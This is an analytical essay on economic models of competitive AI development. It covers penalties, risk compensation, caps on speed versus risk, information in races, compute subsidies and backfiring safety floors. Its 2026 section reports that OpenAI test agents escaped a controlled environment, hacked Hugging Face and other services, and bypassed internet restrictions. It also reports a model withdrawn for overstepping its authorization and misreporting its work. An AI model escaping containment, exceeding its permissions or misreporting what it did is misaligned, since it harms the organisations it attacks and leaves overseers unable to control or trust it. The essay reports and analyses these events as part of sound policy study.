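The experiment gives a reason to doubt that this would work. In a nine-round race, each unsafe round adds about 1 percentage point to a winner's risk of losing the £2 prize when the maximum risk is 10%, about 7 points when it is 60% and 10 points when it is 90%. That is an expected loss of roughly 2p, 13p or 20p per unsafe round. Unsafe work fell by about eight percentage points when the expected loss rose from 2p to 13p, and didn't fall at all when it rose from 13p to 20p. If companies were equally unresponsive, even a penalty that was exactly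 right according to the model could leave most unsafe work in place.

The regulator could set the penalty far above the calculated level, or refuse a licence to anyone who skips the precautions. Either could over-regulate if the technology turns out to be safer than expected. A large penalty might do less damage than the models suggest, though, because developers who respond weakly to penalties would also give up less of their useful work. Their weak response would not limit the damage from licensing, which stops useful and harmful shortcuts alike.

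However, Fernández Domingos and Han varied a risk, not a fine. A setback was uncertain, came only at the end and did not affect anyone who lost the race. A fine that quickly and predictably follows each violation could affect people's behaviour much more, even if the expected loss were the same. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on developers' fear of their own accidents than against penalties in general. It casts most doubt on the compliance zone, where danger alone should keep developers careful, according to the race model.

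If rivals' behaviour matters more than risk, stopping one developer from cutting corners should also help to restrain the other, though this effect is easy to overstate. If the estimate of 1.8 is causal and the rival would otherwise be equally likely to choose either option, preventing one unsafe move would prevent about 0.15 unsafe moves by the rival in the next round and slightly more after that. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend more transparency, monitoring, coordination and credible commitments, which are reasonable ideas, but the experiment tested none of them.

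It is also hard to generalise from these players to AI companies. The players had a few pounds at stake for 20 minutes and would never meet their rival again. A company has years to plan, specialists to advise it, a reputation to protect and shareholders who may punish delay. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who took the risk. People might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or less careful if others bore most of the loss.

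### How AI companies behaved in 2026

In 2026, real companies' decisions gave some indication of how they balance risk against competition. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Over the next four months, OpenAI stopped, delayed or withdrew work on its most advanced models several times.

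| Decision | What preceded it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause in some training, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack in July | Training resumed, and the largest run began again on 28 August |
| Slower development of the Astra model, from 7 August | Tests of its hacking ability | OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Pause in all training of the most capable models, disclosed in late September | An agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
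| Withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra, reported in late September | Tests of whether it kept to its instructions | OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

The first pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. According to the company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer but continued smaller ones. OpenAI says the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work.

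Anthropic also temporarily paused some of its training, as Kahn (2026) noted on 1 September in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*. Its reason was similar to OpenAI's. Test versions of both companies' models had reached other organisations' systems online, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The experiment is tentative evidence that safe choices can spread between rivals as unsafe ones do, so Anthropic may have found it easier to pause once OpenAI had done so. But each company's own problems are enough to explain its decision.

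### Restraint or reaction

A company shows restraint under competition when it gives up speed to avoid a harm that hasn't happened yet, even though its rivals may pull ahead. By this test, the first pause looks mostly like a reaction, because OpenAI paused training only after its agents had attacked other organisations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, weeks before the breach, and that the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation.

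Slowing down after an accident does not necessarily mean that a company was ignoring risk. The players in the experiment knew their exact risk of a setback, while OpenAI had to estimate what its agents might do. A careful company would also slow down after an accident, because it would have learned that the danger was greater than it believed. The June alert shows a different problem, because the staff misjudged whether the activity was dangerous. The race models assume that unsafe work is a deliberate choice. A penalty could still indirectly reduce such mistakes by giving a company a reason to pay for better monitoring.

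The slowdown of Astra is better evidence of restraint, because a test result triggered it and Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the policy required the slowdown and that OpenAI told the White House voluntarily. The decision is hard to separate from the attack, though, because it came less than a month later and OpenAI gives both events as reasons for its new precautions.

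The slowdown was also partial. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), the policy calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards for the critical level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, but let work continue where it met the new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and said the company would release it soon, with tighter limits on its most advanced hacking abilities.

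Public pressure is more likely to have influenced the second pause. The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and while lawmakers were urging AI companies to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). The White House did not apply comparable pressure, and President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

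OpenAI itself gave a technical reason for the pause. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run found a gap in the restrictions meant to block live internet access and used it to put questions to an outside chatbot. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause any activity that triggered one of its most serious alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

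OpenAI's actions during the pause suggest that it was more than a gesture. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed training. It also barred the models from the internet and stopped training the model that had found the gap. But OpenAI decided for itself when the work was good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that had found other weaknesses in its internal systems in an earlier review, had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

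OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra is probably the clearest case of restraint, since a company that cared only about speed might have released it. The model had not harmed anyone, and OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Bloomberg quotes the company as saying that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done.

However, withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra was an unusually small sacrifice, because OpenAI had other models to sell. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before. In late October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also reaches the critical level for hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra followed less than two months after the withdrawal, and only days before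 Anthropic's shares began trading. A model that couldn't be trusted to follow instructions might also have driven business customers away, so commercial caution could explain the decision as well as concern for the public could.

Opinions on the first pause had already split in this way. The news site tbreak quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company had always promised to act if its models' abilities outpaced safety. Gina Neff, who directs a technology research centre at Cambridge, called the pause "the case for safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' own measures are enough without government supervision. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but said that the follow-through would matter.

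By December, companies had a mixed record of following through. OpenAI had paused training twice, for about two weeks and for 11 days, but it kept releasing powerful models between and after the pauses. Anthropic's later delay was longer. Yet Anthropic will wait far less time on its own than Amodei suggests for the whole industry, which indicates that rivals still limit how long even a willing company will hold back. The companies that paused were also among the leaders, and a company struggling to catch up would have had more to lose by stopping.

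## When better safety technology leads to faster development instead of lower risk

If researchers found cheaper ways to make AI systems safe, a company that can't afford to pause could become less dangerous, depending on how it used those methods. It could build the same systems at lower risk, or more powerful systems at the level of risk it already accepted. Economists call it risk compensation when people respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, as when a driver goes faster because the car has better brakes.

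### A race in which safety costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival winning safely at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

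Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the next one by Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's level, *s*. It would then earn *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it let the leader win. These are equal when *s* is Δ/*e*, so the leader can raise its safety to that level, up to the maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's AI has a 70% chance of causing a disaster if enmity is 1, and a 40% chance if enmity is 0.5.

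Armstrong and colleagues do not model safety research directly, but μ can stand in for it. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) note in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that when μ is higher, firms give up a smaller share of their score to reach a given level of safety. Halving the score a firm gives up for a given level of safety is equivalent to doubling μ. The next table shows the average risk of disaster, calculated with the original formula.

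| Teams | Enmity | Safety at full cost (μ = 1) | Safety at half cost (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 42% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 83% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 67% | 45% |

Halving the amount that safety slows a team down lowers the risk in every row, because a trailing team then has to give up twice as much safety to gain the same speed. Halving enmity has exactly the same effect. Bova and colleagues propose to reduce enmity with a windfall clause, in which all firms promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms valued the chosen causes as highly as their own profits, a promise to give away half would halve enmity and cut the risk for two teams from 67% to 42%. Firms would probably value the causes less, so the reduction would be smaller, and a firm that made such profits might be powerful enough to break its promise.

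Safety technology works well in this race partly because the teams cannot use it to build a better product. They cannot change their capability, and every successful AI earns the same prize.

### What firms do with a safety breakthrough

In the safety-performance tradeoff model, which Robert Trager and four colleagues described in a 2022 working paper, each level of safety has a maximum performance that a firm can reach. A firm that accepts more risk can build a more capable system, and earns more from it if no disaster happens. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that turned the model into a web app, compares this to the choice investors make between risk and return.

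The group describes a hypothetical in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems act as people intend, and share it with every company and government. A few years later, the systems on the market are as risky as ever. The breakthrough made any given system safer, but it also made it worthwhile for firms to build more capable and riskier systems to beat their rivals. In the model, this response can cancel the whole safety benefit.

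Seat belts and bicycle helmets also encourage some people to take more risks, but according to Modeling Cooperation, the added risk usually cancels only part of the benefit. The group thinks AI is different mainly because of competition. Firms without rivals can also respond to better safety technology by taking more risks, particularly if other people would bear the harm and no regulator steps in.

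Compensation stops at the model's performance boundary, the level beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. A firm already at the boundary can't use a safety improvement to increase performance further, so its risk falls. For a firm some way below it, the first few improvements may leave the risk unchanged. Its risk starts to fall only once safety is cheap enough for the firm to reach the boundary.

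Safety research therefore helps most when firms care little about safety, because they are already at the boundary. If firms are fairly careful, small improvements may encourage them to take more risks, and only very large improvements are sure to reduce the overall risk. Careless firms still aren't preferable, because they start from a much higher risk.

A safety improvement could leave the total risk higher than before. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice, because the improvement would have to work at every level of performance and the race's winner would have to be determined by one particular formula. Full or partial compensation is the more realistic concern, but the group doesn't estimate how close real companies are to the boundary. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) goes further by calculating how much of the pressure to race comes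 from competition.

### A firm whose risk never changes

A small calculation, made for this text, shows how compensation can be complete even without a rival. A firm chooses a speed *x*. It gains *x*<sup>*k*</sup> if it avoids a disaster, and the probability that it does so is *e*<sup>−*x*/*a*</sup>, where *a* measures the quality of safety technology. The firm chooses *x* to make its expected gain as large as possible:

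*x*<sup>*k*</sup> × *e*<sup>−*x*/*a*</sup>

Going 1% faster raises the gain by about *k*% and lowers the probability of avoiding a disaster by about (*x*/*a*)%. The firm speeds up until the two effects balance, at *x* = *ka*. Its risk of disaster is then

1 − *e*<sup>−*k*</sup>

The risk the firm accepts does not depend on *a*, the quality of its safety technology. If *k* is 0.2, the firm accepts a risk of 18%. When *a* doubles from 1 to 2, the firm doubles its speed from 0.2 to 0.4, which keeps the risk at 18% and raises its expected gain by about 15%. It would gladly adopt the technology, and might truthfully advertise that each step was now half as dangerous.

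A performance boundary changes the result. If technical limits prevent the firm from going faster than 0.2, doubling *a* cuts its risk from 18% to 10%.

The risk also depends on how much the firm gains by going faster. If a new competitor raised *k* from 0.2 to 0.4, the risk would rise to 33%, again regardless of *a*. If a safety breakthrough arrived as competition intensified, risk could therefore rise at the same time, although the breakthrough would not have caused the increase.

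The firm's extra speed fully offsets the safety improvement here because a 1% increase in speed always raises the gain by the same percentage. With many products, customers eventually have as much performance as they can use. If the gain were *x*/(1 + *x*), which levels off as speed increases, doubling *a* from 1 to 2 would lead the firm to speed up from 0.62 to 1, but the risk would still fall from 46% to 39%. If extra speed became more valuable as the firm went faster, as might happen when it is close to winning a winner-takes-all prize, the risk would rise instead.

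### Capping speed or capping risk

Regulation can replace the technical boundary with a legal one. A speed cap limits how fast a firm may develop or release AI, while a risk cap limits the probability of disaster and lets the firm choose its speed. Liability is another option. The next table applies each rule to the same firm, with *k* at 0.2. In the liability case, a disaster does 1 unit of harm to outsiders, equal to what the firm would gain at a speed of 1.

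| Rule | Speed before the advance (*a* = 1) | Speed after (*a* = 2) | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.20 | 0.40 | 18% | 18% |
| Speed cap of 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 18% | 10% |
| Speed cap of 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Risk cap of 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5% | 5% |
| Liability for a loss of 1 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 7% | 8% |

Under a speed cap, the safety advance only lowers risk, whereas under a risk cap the firm uses all of it to develop faster. Liability keeps the risk far below 18%, but the advance then raises it slightly, because faster development has become more profitable while the damages haven't changed. A law that only required firms to adopt the new technology would achieve nothing, because the firm would adopt it and double its speed even without the law.

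A speed cap is not necessarily the best rule. If the firm's gain and the outsiders' loss are all that matter to society, a fully liable firm makes the choice that society would want, so the best speed more than doubles after the advance, from 0.07 to 0.16. A speed cap left at the old best level would then be too strict and would lose about 5% of the value that development could bring, while a risk cap left at its old best level would lose only about 0.1%. These results also depend on extra speed remaining useful. If it brought little extra benefit, society would want most of the advance to go into lower risk.

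A risk cap has a different weakness, which is that someone has to measure the risk. Suppose a firm claims that its new safety method has doubled *a*, but the method doesn't work and *a* is still 1. Under a risk cap of 5%, the regulator lets the firm double its speed, and the true risk rises to almost 10%. Under a speed cap, the false claim makes no difference. Regulators of advanced AI have poor risk estimates, so they have a good reason to limit speed and relax the limit only after independent tests of the new method.

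The waiting period that Amodei proposes for the whole industry is close to a speed cap. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works more like a risk cap, because better safeguards allow OpenAI to continue with a more dangerous model. For example, the limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities may have made its release much safer, but without them OpenAI would have found it harder to justify releasing the model at all under its own policy.

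In addition to capping risk, a regulator could require developers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, as British nuclear operators must. Part of a safety advance would then probably go towards lowering risk, though a firm could argue that slowing down would cost too much for the risk it removed.

### When a safer technology makes a race more dangerous

Modeling Cooperation thought a rise in total risk unlikely, but it happens quite easily in another model by some of the same researchers. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. In each round, a state can wait, use the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting gives it a chance to learn more, and a state that reaches the highest level of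 knowledge can use the technology without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by *e*, again called enmity.

In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. The weaker version also fails half the time, while the most powerful one fails only 5% of the time. For two states that are level, one step short of full knowledge, the model's formulas give these results:

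| Risk each time a state uses the most powerful version | Version the rivals use | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Weaker | 9% |
| 18% | Most powerful | 19% |
| 8% | Most powerful | 8% |

At a risk of 22%, the most powerful version is too dangerous to be worth using. If safety research lowers that risk to 18%, each state has a reason to use it, and the chance of a disaster doubles. The risk would have to fall to about 8% before the states were as safe as they were at the start.

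When one state is ahead, Stafford and colleagues find that the same pattern occurs in steps. If the most powerful version carries a risk below about 17%, both states always use the best version they have. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind prefers to wait. Above 20%, the leader also waits.

These figures assume that rivals settle on the safest equilibrium. At 22% there is also a more dangerous equilibrium, in which both rivals use the most powerful version because each expects the other to. If they were already in that equilibrium, the improvement from 22% to 18% would reduce the chance of a disaster from 23% to 19%. The effect of a safety advance, like that of the performance boundary, therefore depends on how rivals were behaving beforehand.

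Hostile rivals are more likely to be using their most dangerous technology already, so moderate safety improvements are more likely to lower the overall risk. Between friendlier rivals, an improvement must be larger to lower it. Even so, reducing enmity never raises the risk in the model and often lowers it.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is far behind may give up, but one with a reasonable chance of winning may use a technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance more safely. Closing the gap makes the race safer only when enmity is high and the less advanced technology works fairly well, and otherwise makes it more dangerous.

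Both findings also hold when there are more than two competitors, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it. The second case is closer to the race between firms that Han and colleagues modelled, where a setback ruined only the developer who took the risk. But the original model is about states seeking a decisive advantage, whereas a company with a slightly worse product can usually stay in business.

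### What rivals know about each other

Some safety technologies measure danger instead of reducing it. Tests of what a model can do help its developer choose safeguards, but rivals can also learn from published results how far ahead or behind they are. Armstrong and colleagues found that this knowledge could make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams.

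| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Enmity of 1, safety at half the cost | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about their positions, because they have no particular reason to think that a small cut in safety will win the race. Teams that discover they are nearly level cut safety sharply. AI companies can't forget what they know about their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns, neither of which is always safer.

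Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the same race. The team with the highest score is now only more likely to win, rather than certain to win as in the original, and a parameter called decisiveness determines how much more likely. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73% when it is 10 and over 99% when it is 50.

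In this model, publishing capabilities leads rivals to compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but to cut safety to get ahead if they learn that they are close. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger, so public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low when a technology requires a broad search for ideas and high when it improves on something that already exists. By that reasoning, openness helps most early on and could become risky once everyone knows which method works and only needs to carry it out faster.

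Other models give further reasons for openness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms find it harder to hold back together when each can hide its progress until release, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that would stop only if their rivals stopped too, and that end up in a war of attrition when they can't observe each other well. In the forum post *information in risky technology races*, Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against changing one's mind too much because of any single model, including their own.

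### When safety and capability rise together

In the model so far, safety competes with performance, but some research improves both. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and more useful. Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that the tradeoff model leaves out safety research that moves the performance boundary outwards, and expects some compensation when this happens. In the calculation with one firm, if the same discovery doubles *a* and raises the technical limit on speed from 0.2 to 0.3, the risk falls from 18% to 14%, instead of to 10%. If the limit rises to 0.4, the risk stays at 18%.

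Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, warn that naive attempts to make AI safer can backfire, and want researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. They also make a strong case for steady safety work. In a simplified example, raising a system's reliability from 99% to 99.9% makes a permanent catastrophe ten times less likely, so civilisation lasts ten times longer on average. This assumes that developers don't take more risks in response. A firm that fully offset the safety gain would take ten times as many risks, and civilisation would last no longer than before.

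However, Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that designers are more likely to include safety features that are cheap. This matters for firms that would otherwise omit them. The one-firm calculation leaves out this benefit because it assumes that the firm always uses the best safety technology available.

Capability research can also make a developer more careful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that such research leads a reasonable developer to give up more usefulness for safety, if extra usefulness brings diminishing returns. A company whose model already does nearly everything customers want loses little by restricting it. The argument is weaker in a close race, where a small advantage over a rival may be worth a lot even if customers hardly notice it.

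Sometimes a product has to be safe before anyone will buy it. Few people would choose a fast self-driving car that often crashed, so its maker has a commercial reason to invest in safety. Buyers create this incentive only for harms that they can see and that affect them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives recommendation algorithms and addictive content as examples of harm that market competition has failed to prevent. Some of that harm falls on society as a whole, and users may not recognise the harm to themselves.

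Safety research may also simply take longer than capability research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of the top speed of development, and danger begins when AI gets ahead of it. Two level firms can race, or keep pace with safety and avoid the danger. If the yearly probability of disaster is constant once AI is ahead, keeping pace is worth more to both firms when that probability exceeds

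(1 − *g*) × (α − β)

Here α − β is the rate at which each firm's profits would grow if both developed at top speed. If that rate is 10% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, restraint pays when the yearly risk is above 5%. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, the threshold falls to 2%. Faster safety research thus makes firms more willing to hold back, which is the reverse of risk compensation. They give up less growth by waiting, and waiting removes the danger entirely.

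A firm may race because it expects its rival to. Even when safety advances almost as fast as AI can, the model still has an equilibrium in which both firms race, unless the danger is high enough. Faster safety research means firms give up less by agreeing to slow down, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

### Cheaper computing power and subsidies for careful firms

A government might try to influence safety through the resources developers buy. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), firms buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance determines each firm's chance of winning a prize, and safety determines the chance of avoiding a disaster that would hurt every firm.

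The effect of cheaper computing power depends on three numbers. The first two, α and β, measure how quickly safety and performance improve with the computing power devoted to each. The third, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If a firm multiplies both kinds of spending by *m*, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

*m*<sup>α − θβ</sup>

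For identical firms, a higher price of computing power makes disaster less likely if θ is greater than α/β, and more likely if θ is smaller. (The paper's introduction reverses this condition, but its formula and chart match the version given here.) Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a firm has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster. If the firm doubles both kinds of spending, that chance rises to about 91% when θ is 0.5 and falls to about 88% when θ is 1.5. A tax on computing power would therefore reduce risk only if powerful systems were much harder to make safe than weaker ones. As evidence that safety may keep up, Jensen and colleagues cite a finding that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly as they get larger, but this is weak evidence for a forecast about much more capable systems.

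A small subsidy to one firm may also intensify the race, but a large enough one makes disaster as unlikely as the government wishes. Rivals can no longer compete, so the favoured firm can stop worrying about performance and spend its subsidised computing power on safety. This works only if the firm cares about nothing except winning. A firm that valued a more powerful AI for its own sake might keep accelerating, and the public would have paid to create a monopoly.

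The model supports subsidising the more careful firm only under certain conditions. Jensen and colleagues define a careful firm as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the careful firm's rival thinks safety is very easy, subsidising the careful firm is the better choice. If their beliefs differ only somewhat, the subsidy often increases the risk. The model also doesn't support the subsidy when every firm can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins.

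A firm might instead be careful because it would lose more in a disaster. Subsidising its less careful rival is then often safer than subsidising the firm itself. A subsidy for the careful firm puts pressure on the rival, which responds by neglecting safety. A subsidy for the rival relieves that pressure, and the careful firm, now behind, still won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. However, most governments would struggle to defend paying the less careful company, and firms that expected such a policy would have a reason to appear reckless.

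Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameter values and kept the claims that held in all of them. They did not prove these results mathematically. The model's firms do all of their own safety work, whereas in practice one company often builds a general-purpose AI model and another turns it into a product.

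## How a weak safety requirement can make products less safe

When two companies share the work on an AI product, a regulator has to choose which one to regulate. A rule for the company that finishes the product also affects the company that supplies the model, because the supplier can now predict how much safety work its customer will have to do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can leave the finished product less safe than no rule would.

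### A product built by two firms

In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist adapts it for one market, such as healthcare or law. The system has two qualities, performance and safety, and customers pay more for a product with more of either. The firms share the revenue in fixed proportions. A regulator can set a safety floor, which is a minimum level of safety that the law requires, for the developer's system, for the finished product or for both. The game then has four steps:

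1. The regulator announces the floors.
2. The developer decides how much performance and safety to build in, and pays for them.
3. The specialist decides how much of each to add, pays for its additions and sells the product.
4. The firms divide the revenue.

If either firm refuses to take part, both earn nothing. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the work it does, so doubling the work quadruples the cost.

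An early version of the paper by Laufer and colleagues contains a simpler game with safety as the only quality. Let *x* be the safety of the developer's system and *y* the safety of the finished product. If the product earns *y* and the firms split the revenue equally, their profits are:

developer: *y*/2 − *x*<sup>2</sup>

specialist: *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)<sup>2</sup>

Laufer and colleagues solve the game by starting from the last decision and working backwards. The specialist gains 0.5 for each unit of safety it adds, but beyond 0.25 units, adding more would cost more than it gains, so it adds 0.25 to whatever system it receives. The developer knows this, makes the same calculation for its own work, and also adds 0.25. The product therefore has a safety of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

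### Why a floor on the specialist alone can backfire

Suppose the regulator now requires the finished product to have a safety of at least 0.4. This seems harmless, since the firms already reach 0.5, but it changes what the developer can get away with:

1. Before the rule, a developer that did no safety work would have received half the revenue from a product with a safety of only 0.25. It would have earned 0.125 instead of 0.1875.
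2. Under the rule, the specialist must bring even a system with no safety work up to 0.4. This costs it 0.16 and earns it 0.2, so it complies for a profit of 0.04 rather than lose the market.
3. The developer can now spend nothing and still receive half the revenue from a product at 0.4. It earns 0.2, which is more than before, so it stops its safety work.
4. The specialist goes no further than 0.4, because any extra safety would cost it more than it earned.

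Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which Laufer and colleagues call backfiring. This differs from risk compensation because neither firm uses the saving to go faster. One firm leaves some safety work to the other, which does only part of it. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duties on their suppliers, who might then relax their checks.

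The next table applies the same equations to several floors.

| Floor on the finished product | Developer's safety work | Specialist's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |

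Every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 makes products less safe than having no floor. A regulator who tightened the rule gradually would see no effect up to 0.37, and then safety would suddenly fall by about a quarter. It would not return to its original level until the floor reached 0.5.

The dangerous range is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue, because it then gains more by leaving the costs to the specialist. If the developer's share is 20%, floors between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire. If its share is 80%, the range starts at about 0.30.

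The problem remains even if the firms renegotiate their shares once they know about the rule. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, the floor is 0.49 and the firms choose the split that maximizes their combined profit. The developer's share rises to about 88%, which gives it reason to do half of the safety work. Even so, the product's safety goes no higher than 0.49, and the firms' combined profit is slightly lower than with no rule. Computer simulations of the game with both qualities also found backfiring under three bargaining methods.

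### How general the effect is

A safety requirement can make a product less safe only if it is weak, meaning that the minimum it sets is no higher than the safety the firms would have reached without it. Both firms must also receive some of the revenue and be willing to do some safety work without being required to. If the product would have had no safety at all without the rule, no minimum could make it less safe.

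When performance is part of the game, the result also depends on whether work on one quality makes the other more expensive. Let *c*<sub>P</sub> and *c*<sub>S</sub> measure how costly performance and safety are by themselves, *c*<sub>PS</sub> how much they interfere with each other, and *r*<sub>P</sub> and *r*<sub>S</sub> how much customers pay for each. For both firms, Laufer and colleagues require that

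*c*<sub>PS</sub> < the smallest of √(*c*<sub>P</sub>*c*<sub>S</sub>), *c*<sub>P</sub>*r*<sub>S</sub>/*r*<sub>P</sub> and *c*<sub>S</sub>*r*<sub>P</sub>/*r*<sub>S</sub>

If this holds, each firm would invest in both qualities without a rule, and some weak floor on the specialist alone will backfire. The condition covers every case in which the two qualities are independent or help each other, and some in which they conflict. (The revised paper states the theorem for a floor just below the developer's own level of safety, but it appears to mean the final level. In the example, a floor just below 0.25 changes nothing.)

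The proof depends on costs rising with the square of the work and on one developer serving one specialist. A developer with competitors might lose customers if it handed over a less safe system, but Laufer and colleagues leave competition to future work. The firms in their model can also agree only on how to share revenue. If a specialist could write a level of safety into its contract and check that the developer met it, the developer could not withdraw its safety work so easily.

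### When rules for both firms help them both

A stricter, better-placed rule can raise both safety and profits. Suppose the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the developer's system and 1 from the finished product. Each firm then contributes 0.5, safety doubles, and each firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

The firms could not achieve this with an informal promise. If the developer did its 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the agreed 0.5. The product would reach only 0.75, the specialist would earn about 0.31, and the developer's profit would fall to 0.125. A developer that foresaw this would not do the extra work. The law removes the problem because each firm knows the other has to do its part.

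The same equations show how much depends on which firm the rule binds.

| Rule | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Developer's system at least 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Finished product at least 1 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer's system at least 0.5 and finished product at least 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A rule that applies only to the developer does not make the product less safe, because the specialist still adds its usual 0.25. But the developer pays for the improvement and the specialist gets most of the benefit. A strict rule that applies only to the finished product achieves a safety of 1. However, the developer does just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit, so a real specialist with fixed costs such as rent would probably close.

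Laufer and colleagues prove that safety floors set slightly above what each firm would do anyway raise both firms' profits, as long as performance and safety help or hinder each other only weakly. The proof doesn't apply when the two strongly help each other, because the market may already reward enough joint investment. A floor can also be too high. When the firms share the work equally, both gain from any required safety level between 0.5 and 1.5, both lose above 1.5, and neither will make the product above 2.

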